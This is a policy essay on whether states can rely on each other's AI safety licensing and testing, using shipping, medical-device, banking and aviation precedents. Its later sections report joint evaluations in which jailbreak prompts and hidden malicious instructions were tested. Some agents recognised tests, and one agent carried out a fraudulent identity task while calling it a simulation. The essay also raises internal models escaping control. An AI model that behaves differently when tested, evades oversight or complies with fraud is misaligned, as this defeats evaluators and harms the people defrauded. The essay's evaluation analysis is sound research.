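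In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker that Liberia had flagged and certified, broke up off Brittany, and European governments had to deal with the oil that covered the coast. In 1982 they set up the Paris MoU, an agreement under which officials in each member's ports inspect foreign ships against international safety rules and hold dangerous ones until their owners fix them.

In 2025 the officials carried out 16,474 inspections, detained 688 ships and banned 19 from the region's ports, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They also place each flag on a white, grey or black list, based on detentions over three years.

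| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three biggest open registers are all on the white list, so the flags that attracted the most ships are not the most dangerous. They still do worse than Denmark, and inspectors detained Panama's ships more than four times as often as Denmark's. Because inspectors concentrate on ships they expect to be risky, these detention rates probably overstate the share of bad ships under each flag.

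The lists give flag states a commercial reason to improve. Only ships from white-list flags can qualify as low risk, and inspectors visit low-risk ships less often, which saves their owners time. The Faroese Maritime Authority's *Faroe Islands remain on the Paris MoU White list* (2026) reports that the islands had eight detentions in three years and dropped from 30th to 37th among the 40 flags on the white list. The islands responded by increasing inspections of their own ships to reverse the trend.

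Showing that inspections prevent accidents is harder. The Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris agreement, considers its effectiveness proved because the casualty rate has fallen and correlates strongly with the detention rate, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But the Tokyo MoU is judging its own work, and ships also became newer and better equipped, which may have reduced casualties too.

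Some shipowners evade the inspectors. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships passing through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Its detention rate rose from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025. In the Black Sea the rate reached 6.78%, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) describes a growing number of ships sailing with fraudulent registrations and certificates. The International Maritime Organization is working on registration guidelines, partly to deal with this fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that they will not be mandatory.

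The closest AI equivalent of a port inspection would be for B to accept A's licence but test a sample of models itself, publish the results by licensing state and block the models that fail. In the worked example, this would raise the chance that B catches A. Port inspectors have two advantages that an AI regulator in B would lack. They check ships against international rules that flag states have also accepted, and they can board the ships. B could question a model through the interface that customers use, but it couldn't inspect the developer's offices in A, and it wouldn't get to test a model that the developer never sold in B.

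### The PIP breast implants

Under Europe's system for medical devices, a manufacturer can choose an assessor, called a notified body, in any member state, and the other states then have to let the certified device in. From 1997 the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. By then, surgeons had put PIP implants into as many as 400,000 women around the world.

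TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the industrial silicone and the records of it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records, though it did have to act on evidence that something was wrong. Such evidence had existed since 2000, when the FDA inspected the factory and sent PIP a warning letter about how it made saline implants for the American market. European authorities let PIP continue for another ten years.

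The PIP case doesn't show a race between states. The company committed fraud, and there is little sign that it picked a German assessor because Germany was lax. A better test came in 2012, when reporters for the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* approached several notified bodies with an invented hip implant that resembled one its manufacturer had recalled. Some were willing to approve it. Manufacturers pay the notified bodies that assess them, and a manufacturer that expects a strict assessment in one country can go to another.

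The EU responded by tightening control of the assessors. Teams that include experts from other member states now help examine notified bodies, and the bodies must make surprise visits to manufacturers. Many notified bodies lost their status or gave it up.

Paying assessors differently might help too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments require AI companies to hire private regulators. Good detection costs a regulator money, and companies behave more safely when they see that a regulator has invested in it. A flat government fee doesn't encourage this investment, because careless regulators get the same fee. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, because a regulator good enough to deter misconduct would find few unsafe companies and earn almost nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay each regulator unless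 it missed something it should have found.

This would fit mutual recognition quite well, because B could ask A to withhold payment when an A-certified model failed in B. But someone still has to check the assessors' work. In the paper's model, that is a government regulator with enough capacity to monitor the market itself.

### AIG and its thrift supervisor

Europe had formally accepted the supervisor of AIG, the American insurer that nearly collapsed in 2008. In 1999 AIG obtained a charter for a small thrift, or savings bank, which made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) the supervisor of the whole group. At the end of 2007 AIG operated in 130 countries and had assets of $1 trillion, of which the thrift held about $1.1 billion.

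A 2002 EU law required European supervisors to check whether foreign financial groups had equivalent supervision at home. If a group didn't, the Europeans could supervise it themselves. EU committees issued general guidance on American agencies in 2004, but a national supervisor called the coordinator made the decision for each group. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn on American International Group* (2010), Finn, a regional director of the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), told a congressional panel that the OTS learned in January 2007 that the coordinator considered OTS supervision equivalent. He didn't name the coordinator. The European Commission's *Identification of Financial Conglomerates* (2007) lists France's banking supervisor, the Commission Bancaire, as the potential coordinator for AIG, so the French probably made the decision.

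European supervisors had a chance to reconsider in February 2008, seven months before AIG's rescue, when two of their committees, CEBS and IWCFC, presented a review of American supervision in *IWCFC and CEBS advice to the EU Commission* (2008). The committees concluded that the OTS met the EU's objectives and had extensive enforcement powers. They repeated a 2004 warning that the OTS judged each group's capital case by case, without a standard method, but didn't consider this serious enough to change their answer.

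The committees relied mainly on a questionnaire that the American agencies had filled in about themselves. They also asked European supervisors about working with the Americans, and most reported good cooperation. To save work, the committees concentrated on what had changed since 2004 and didn't reassess the whole system.

According to Finn, Congress had designed the OTS's powers mainly to protect the thrift, and European recognition added nothing to them. The derivatives that sank AIG came from a different subsidiary, which had no dealings with the thrift. So the Europeans relied on the OTS for something it wasn't really meant to do. Finn had an obvious interest in this account because it excused his agency, but the size of the thrift supports it.

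AIG is weaker evidence of a race than people sometimes suggest. The subsidiary wrote most of the contracts between 2003 and 2005 and stopped taking on new ones in December 2005, more than a year before the decision that Finn describes. That decision can't have caused the risk, but it gave European supervisors less reason to look for it while there was still time to prepare. The OTS grew more critical and lowered AIG's rating in March 2008, a month after the European committees gave their approval.

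By April 2009 AIG had received nearly $180 billion in American government support, according to Insurance Journal (2009). The article quoted a European insurance regulator who called AIG "a case study of the problems of fragmented regulation". Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. ThinkAdvisor's *AIG has been federally regulated since September* (2012) reports that the Federal Reserve took over supervision of AIG as a whole.

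B could easily make the same mistake with AI. A's regulator might be honest, skilled and helpful, but have authority only over models that a developer releases to the public. If the main danger came from a model that the developer used internally, a questionnaire about testing standards and cooperation would not reveal this gap in the regulator's authority. B's officials would need to ask what A's regulator can inspect within the company, what it can order the company to do and whether it has ever used these powers.

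### Stricter rules in return for access

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how trade can spread strict rules. He called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers built cleaner cars so they could sell there, which gave them less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's existing level.

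California could do this because it could keep dirty cars out. If it had had to accept any car another state approved, manufacturers could have ignored its limits. Full mutual recognition would take away B's power to keep out AI systems approved by A, along with most of its influence over A's rules, while an equivalence determination lets B keep both.

The EU's rules on personal data show what this can achieve. Companies can send data freely from the EU to any country whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate, which is a form of equivalence determination. To get this status, which it received in January 2019, Japan adopted extra rules for data from Europe, with a broader definition of sensitive data and new rights over data that companies planned to delete within six months. In a 2020 reform, Japan extended the rights over short-lived data to everyone, including its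 own citizens.

South Korea had to change its data protection commission, whose lack of independence and enforcement powers had stalled early talks with the EU. The Korean parliament gave the commission both in 2020, and the EU granted adequacy in December 2021. Japan and South Korea also had domestic reasons to strengthen their laws, so the prospect of EU recognition doesn't fully explain the changes. But Japan's rules for European data served only to secure that recognition, and Korea fixed the defect that had held up its talks.

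The EU got less from the United States. Its Court of Justice struck down the Commission's arrangements for data transfers to American companies in 2015 and again in 2020, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Each time, the Commission negotiated a replacement. The United States made concessions, including new limits on surveillance and a special court for complaints in 2022, but Congress never passed a general privacy law like Europe's. European businesses relied too heavily on American cloud and internet companies for a long interruption in transfers to be realistic. Most leading frontier AI developers are American too, so the EU would probably have similarly limited leverage in demanding stricter AI rules.

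## Does recognition protect a state when a failure abroad harms everyone?

Carmakers cleaned up their cars and flag states improved their fleets because other governments could keep out bad cars and ships. This power also protects a state directly. If officials in B turn back toasters that catch fire, those toasters won't burn down houses in B, even if the factory in A stays careless.

Frontier AI only partly fits this product-safety approach. If a chatbot from A gives dangerous medical advice, B can ban it and prevent most of the harm. But a ban doesn't prevent damage from a model that its developer is still training or using internally. It also doesn't stop a thief from copying the model, or someone in a third country from using it to attack people in B.

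### Harm without a sale

Developers use their best models internally before selling them, if they sell them at all. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It also cites a finding by the evaluator METR that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

Internal models often have fewer safeguards too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code and launch training runs, which customers' chatbots can't do. If such a system escaped its developer's control or an employee misused it, the damage could reach B over the internet even though nobody in B had bought anything.

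A model's weights are a file, so a thief needs only one copy. Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than building it, so a stolen model would be useful to many people who could never have trained one. They also warn that someone could release an AI-designed biological or chemical agent far from where it was designed.

Some developers publish their weights deliberately. B can forbid its own companies to offer such a model, but it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can try to remove the safeguards. The threat of a ban is also weaker against these developers, because they lose little if B bans a model they give away.

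### A developer that sells nothing abroad

In the earlier numerical example, a strict licence cost 10 and left a harm of 4, while a lax licence cost 2 and left a harm of 16. Each state bore half the total harm. Without recognition, A stayed strict because its developer had to meet B's rules to sell in B.

Now suppose that A's developer sells nothing in B, while B's own developer still follows strict rules. Under strict rules, A bears 10 plus half of 8, or 14. Under lax rules, it bears 2 plus half of 20, or 12. A is therefore better off with lax rules, but they raise B's total from 14 to 20.

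These are the same totals as when B recognized A's licences and A took advantage of it. This time B has recognized no licences, so it has no recognition to withdraw. Even if B announced that it would never accept a licence from A, A's total would still be 12.

### Icesave

Britain and the Netherlands learned in 2008 that a home state may owe little to people abroad. The European Economic Area extends much of the EU's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Under its rules, a bank from one member could open branches in the others without a new licence. The home state monitored the bank's solvency, and that state's guarantee fund covered savers at every branch, with a limit of at least €20,000 each.

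The Icelandic bank Landsbanki used these rules to sell online savings accounts called Icesave, as the EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) recounts. It launched the accounts in Britain in October 2006 and faced a run by British savers from February to April 2008. Landsbanki still opened its Dutch branch in May, and the Netherlands could not block it because the bank did not need a Dutch licence.

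Landsbanki's Icesave websites stopped working on October 6, 2008, and the bank collapsed the next day. The collapse affected hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers (EurActiv, 2013). Iceland moved domestic customers' deposits into a new bank but left those at foreign branches behind. Its guarantee fund had to hold only 1% of the deposits it covered, and 93% of the country's commercial banking sector had failed by March 2009.

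Britain repaid its retail savers in full, and the Netherlands paid account holders up to €100,000 each. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European Economic Area rules in Iceland, then sued Iceland for failing to ensure that savers abroad got the guaranteed minimum. The EFTA Court dismissed the case in January 2013, holding that the law didn't oblige Iceland to ensure payment in a crisis of that size (*Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the case of Icesave dismissed*, 2013). A year later, DutchNews.nl reported that the British and Dutch authorities had filed claims of up to €3.5 billion against Iceland's guarantee fund.

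Sanchez-Graells's *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do* criticized the ruling for making cross-border guarantees much less effective. But Iceland's defence had some merit, since it argued that a state forced to back its banks in a general collapse could go bankrupt with them. The court also applied the law as it stood in 2008, before reforms to protect savers.

A promise by A to compensate B for an AI disaster would have the same weakness. It would be least reliable after the worst disasters, when A would probably be paying for damage at home, so B would be wise to plan as if no money were coming.

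Icesave was an easier case than frontier AI in one respect. British savers lost access to their money because Landsbanki was allowed to operate in Britain, so a power to keep it out would have protected them. B could suffer similar losses from an accident at an AI company that it had never allowed into its market.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely on the manufacturer's home authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, and its European counterpart, EASA, then validates them with a more limited check. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that an agreement in force since 2011 had steadily reduced EASA's role, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

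Both agencies approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency's team had concentrated on differences between the two sides' rules and on the main new features pointed out to it, such as the engines and cockpit displays. Boeing had also added MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically, but according to EASA, nobody had adequately flagged it as new or critical.

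MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, MCAS could push the plane's nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018. Nine days later the FAA issued emergency instructions for pilots, which EASA endorsed the same day. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March, bringing the death toll to 346.

The FAA then asked nine foreign authorities, including those of the EU and China, to join it and NASA in a review of how it had certified the plane's flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) sets out what they found:

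- The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and there were signs of undue pressure on them.
- The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. A shortage of staff may have contributed.
- MCAS became much more aggressive during development, but some certification documents didn't reflect the changes.
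- The draft manual for pilots lost its information about MCAS, so the FAA board that assesses training needs wasn't fully aware of the system.

EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. A foreign regulator that read only the FAA's certificate could not have known that the FAA had relied on Boeing. The same could happen in AI if state A's regulator lets a developer test its own models and state B accepts the result as if A's regulator had done the testing.

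Regulators normally accepted each other's assessments, but Europe's regulator, EASA, refused to leave the MAX to the FAA, as Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings* reported. EASA's review took more than 20 months and included its own flight tests and simulator sessions.

The second review, by EASA, was worthwhile. It found that damage to one bundle of wires could also force the plane's nose down, and some of its simulator results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA prohibited a type of high-precision navigation because its tests didn't fully support allowing it.

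Ky said EASA would be more involved in checking future American, Canadian and Brazilian designs, according to Bloomberg's *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*. AirInsight reports that the parallel checks added months and sometimes years to the certification of several Boeing aircraft. The FAA also changed its approach. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX, in August 2026, it stressed that it had performed or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work (FAA, 2026).

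Trust has since recovered. EASA's current director told Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters in March 2026 that the two agencies were again working as "trustful partners". The recovery took about seven years from the second crash, even though the regulators had known each other for decades and could study the wreckage.

Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in Europe protected people who flew there, but Europeans who flew elsewhere depended on other countries to ground it too. An accident with an internal AI model could harm even people in state B who never left.

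### Would a single standard have helped?

Both systems already had important rules in common, so these cases don't show that states should agree on one set of rules instead of trusting each other's. European law set the €20,000 minimum that Iceland's fund couldn't pay. Aviation authorities had also harmonized their rule for approving modified versions of older aircraft. JATR found that the certification had followed this rule, which worked well for individual changes but didn't adequately address their effect on the aircraft as a whole. EASA might have missed the same danger even if it had applied the rule more thoroughly.

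A single AI standard would leave B just as exposed to a developer's internal failures unless someone inspected the company on site. Kwon and Casper point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, with real-time access to monitoring data. Governments could agree to similar oversight of AI developers whether or not they adopt identical rules.

### Access as a condition of recognition

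B could offer to recognize A's licences only if A lets it see what happens before release. It might ask for A's reports on internal use, prompt notice of incidents inside the company, and a chance to question A's testers about unreleased models.

The MAX case suggests another condition, that B should be able to choose what it examines. EASA focused on what others had highlighted and missed the system involved in the crashes. It now publishes a list of "safety emphasis items" for American projects it validates, and the December 2025 revision added multicore processors and the risk of planes running off the runway (EASA, 2025). An AI regulator in B could keep a similar list, perhaps starting with models that automate AI research, and update it as risks change.

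Recognition helps here because it lowers the cost of access to B's market. Suppose A's developer could earn 4 by selling in B, and B will admit it only while A supervises the whole company strictly. If B repeats A's tests, strict rules cost A 13, which is 17 minus the 4 in earnings. Lax rules, without those sales, cost it 12, so A turns lax. If B accepts A's tests, the duplicate costs disappear and strict rules cost A 10, so A stays strict.

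In this example, sales in B must be worth more than 5 to keep A strict without recognition, but only more than 2 with it. This assumes that B can tell whether A is strict inside the company, which is why the access matters.

A will worry that foreign officials want to copy its developer's technology. Trager and colleagues would leave direct contact with developers to national regulators, partly to protect the developers' secrets. B would not need the model weights, and could probably accept this arrangement if it could choose some of the questions and see the evidence behind the answers.

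### What regulators can see now

B can't get information from A that A doesn't have. Kwon and Casper examined how far the main American and European rules covered internal use as of January 2026.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the regulator gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, once a company builds the model into a working system | Safety framework and serious incident reports | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
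| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | No independent check of the summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers with a model developed, deployed or operating in the state | Much the same, plus a register of developers | No independent check of the summaries |
| Federal AI risk evaluation bill (not law) | Yes, on paper | Code, training data and weights on request | The penalty applies only if the model leaves the company |

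California's and New York's laws are the most explicit about internal use. They require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer could therefore move from experiments to daily reliance without deciding that its use had become extensive.

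Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers a developer's internal use of its own models. The best argument that it does is that a model counts as on the market once the developer builds it into a system for the developer's own use. But the Act's recitals exempt purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

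Even on a broad reading, the Act would apply to a foreign company's internal system only if the system had some link to the EU, such as staff who use it there or results that the company sends there. It probably wouldn't apply to a developer that kept both the system and its results in California. The EU would then depend on California's summaries, which the state has no duty to share.

The White House accord of September 2026 might reach further into companies, but it is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

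The most direct international promise came on November 9, 2026, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments recognized that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, and the Icesave dispute is a good reason to settle that in advance.

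The rest of the declaration is weaker. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards from open models, but don't promise to withhold any of those models. A shutdown switch that works only on models the developer controls can't stop copies run from stolen or published weights. The signatories want to share information about serious incidents, but will only explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties.

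Nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, signed in Paris, along with nine companies. The United States and China didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore made promises about what happens inside their companies, but the US government, which is best placed to check, made none. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six companies that signed the White House accord. Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in Paris, while Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not.

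### A state that doesn't need the market

Conditional recognition works only if A wants something from B. If sales in B are worth only 1 to A's developer, strict rules leave A with 13 and lax rules leave it with 12, so A declines the offer. A government project that never sells anything would be even harder to influence, and so would a developer with a large enough home market.

Commercial developers may also come to need foreign customers less. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research gains from the model without selling it. If those gains grow faster than its foreign sales, B's market will matter less to the company just as its internal models become more dangerous.

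States could also apply pressure by banning imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from countries that don't meet an international standard, as Trager and colleagues suggest. Such a ban could affect a developer that sells nothing abroad but helps A's carmakers design cars for export. It would be hard to enforce, since a customs officer can't tell from a car which model helped design it.

They also suggest restricting exports of specialized AI chips to those countries. Chips are easier to control because few places make them, but for the same reason few states could impose such restrictions. The restrictions would do little against a state that makes its own chips or already has enough, and even less against someone running a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

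B may do better to convince A that lax rules are dangerous for A itself. Suppose joint tests persuaded A's officials that strict rules would prevent 20 in harm instead of 12. A's half would then be 10, more than the 8 it saves with lax rules, so it would choose strict rules even if it sold nothing in B.

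## Can one state rely on another's safety tests?

Joint tests would change minds in A only if officials there believed the results. Recognition also depends on believing the results. Before B accepts a test from A, it needs to know what A's institute measured and whether B's own testers would have got a similar answer.

Governments have started to find out how often that happens. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none since. The institutes ran them more to improve their methods than to judge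 particular models, so the exercises are good evidence on whether two governments can get the same answer.

### The same model, different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results that November. All three tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on easy public tests, including a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. For GSM8K, each institute gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model still scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one, so the Singaporean team counted almost three times as many wrong answers.

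The teams then shared their code and output logs and found the cause. They had allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Once they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

They found a bigger gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The institutes chose to prompt the model differently for this test. The American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time refining the prompt, while the other two gave it basic instructions.

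| Test | US | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, % correct | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging |
| Reading, F1 score (a measure of accuracy, out of 100) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

Suppose B's law required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more on a test of a dangerous skill. If the testers' scores differed as they did on the reading test, the same model would need the safeguards if the Americans had tested it but not if the British or Singaporeans had. Debugging wouldn't close the gap, because nobody made a mistake. B would have to specify in advance how hard testers must work to bring out a model's abilities.

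The maths result is more encouraging, since three competent teams tracked down the problem within weeks. But they noticed it only because all three had run the test and could compare logs. If B had received only Singapore's first score, it would have had no reason to doubt it. In a test of dangerous skills, a score that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

### Ten languages and a copyright problem

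The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results but does not identify which model produced which results. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and the gap stayed within about 10 to 15%.

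A third language model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grader had passed the answer. A Japanese regulator that accepted only the automated grades would have relied on labels that Japanese-speaking reviewers rejected almost one time in five.

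Some disagreements came from differences in law, not from the quality of the testing. The Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test for misuse didn't work there. The poem is under copyright in Britain until the end of 2035, so an answer that failed in Britain could be acceptable in Canada even if both countries ran the test identically. This problem should be smaller for weapons, where governments agree much more closely on what they want to prevent.

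The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the UK ran. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members agreed on all the prompting methods before they started, and that this made the review faster than in the first exercise.

### Agents are harder to test

In July 2025 the Network turned to testing agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

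In the tests on fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Model A passed an average of 46% of them (about 33% to 57%, depending on the language), and Model B passed 23% (14% to 35%). Automated grading was worse than in the second exercise. The better of two grader models disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so only the broad direction of the change is informative.

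The pass rates also mixed safety with competence, so a regulator that saw only the scores could mistake incompetence for caution. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but it failed an ordinary task if it couldn't work the tools. The Canadian team found that hidden malicious instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the models were worse at following the Farsi instructions, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

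The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models' hacking ability on two collections of puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made little difference, but the choice of puzzles mattered much more. Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on the Intercode puzzles but only about 11% on the harder Cybench ones. If state A reported its result on one collection and state B had set its threshold for the other, comparing the two would be meaningless.

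Chance also affected the results. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle, and Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others. A single run could easily have made it look much better or worse at a given task. Extra runs did little to reduce the uncertainty after about five attempts, so this problem is fairly easy to fix.

Broken tests are more worrying. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, the prompt told the model to open encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such faults make a model seem less capable of hacking than it is, so its developer has no reason to complain about them.

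The write-up also contains an error. The detailed results show that Model E did worse when testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. The summary of findings swaps the two models, so a regulator in B who read only the summary would have corrected for the wrong one.

Checking such things takes staff and computing power, and members don't have equal access to either. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Canada analysed the Farsi and Cantonese results, but there is no record that either ran a model in any exercise. The published documents don't show whether they chose this division of work. A state in their position could understand A's report but might not be able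 to repeat the test.

### What the Network has agreed

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points that members agreed on and published in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also look for faults, for example by reading transcripts, say how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Most of these points respond directly to problems that the joint exercises had exposed.

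The open questions are at least as important for recognition. Members hadn't settled what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret, or how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone. They also couldn't agree on how flexible a report template should be. This matters because B can't process foreign test reports quickly if every institute leaves out something different.

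The members may also want different things from this work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American centre takes part to promote practices that, among other things, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Countries with different values can still use the same measurements, but this aim would be an awkward starting point for recognition that included China.

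In July 2026 the Network completed its first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to score every model the same way, but to adapt their prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. It also advises them to record each change and its effect, and to check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers. With those records, B could at least see why its score differed from A's.

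The guidance covers a narrow kind of test, though. It deals with existing tests that a computer can grade, mostly tests of capability.

| Evidence B might want from A | Does the July 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Score on an existing, automatically graded capability test | Yes |
| Whether safeguards hold up against deliberate attack | No |
| What the model can do as an agent | Only partly; many of the practices apply, but agents raise further problems |
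| How much the model helps a person compared with, say, an internet search | No |
| How likely the model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its users | No |
| What the results mean | No |

B could reasonably accept a score of the first kind if it came with the settings, the logs and an estimate of uncertainty. B could use the score to set aside models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous, and spend its time on the rest. It couldn't license a powerful model on this evidence. The guidance explicitly leaves out tests like the one imagined in the first section, where A's institute measured how much a model helps a novice grow a dangerous pathogen.

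The Network wrote the guidance to help outside evaluators who work for businesses and governments run better tests that are easier to compare. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't commit any government to accept the results. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

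### One test for the whole Network

The Future Society, a think tank, had hoped the Network would go further. *Safer together*, which it published before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, suggested that members could recognize each other's evaluations, so that a model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all of them.

The think tank listed several obstacles to closer collaboration, including different national priorities and laws, unequal resources and the difficulty of handling sensitive data. It also discussed letting institutes specialize, but warned that depending on each other in critical areas could be very damaging, because a political dispute might end the collaboration. The warning also applies to recognition. An institute that stopped testing for weapons risks and relied on a partner's tests would need years to rebuild its team if the partner stopped sharing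 results.

Mutual recognition might also discourage developers from cooperating. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, point out that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results. Most of this testing is voluntary, so wider recognition could lead to fewer tests.

"Credibility" could mean that B's testers read A's report before deciding what to examine themselves, which members could start doing now. It could also mean that B skips its own tests, but B would then lose the second check that exposed Singapore's problem with the maths test. B could keep some of that protection by spot-checking A's tests, much as port inspectors check ships.

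### Why a sound test may not transfer

A test can be accurate in one state's laboratory and still mislead another state, partly because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least two English tasks in which Model A seemed to recognize the test, and at least five in which Model B did. In one task, the user asked the agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so, described the task as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly.

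Seven cases out of roughly 300 isn't many, and unrealistic tools explain much of it. But the testers can't easily tell whether recognizing a test makes a model behave better or worse. That agent may have behaved worse than usual because it treated nothing as real, while a model trying to pass might behave better. A's test environment may also be easier to recognize than B's, particularly if A publishes its methods and the developer's next model learns from them. This is a good reason for B to keep its own test environment, even if it accepts most of A's results.

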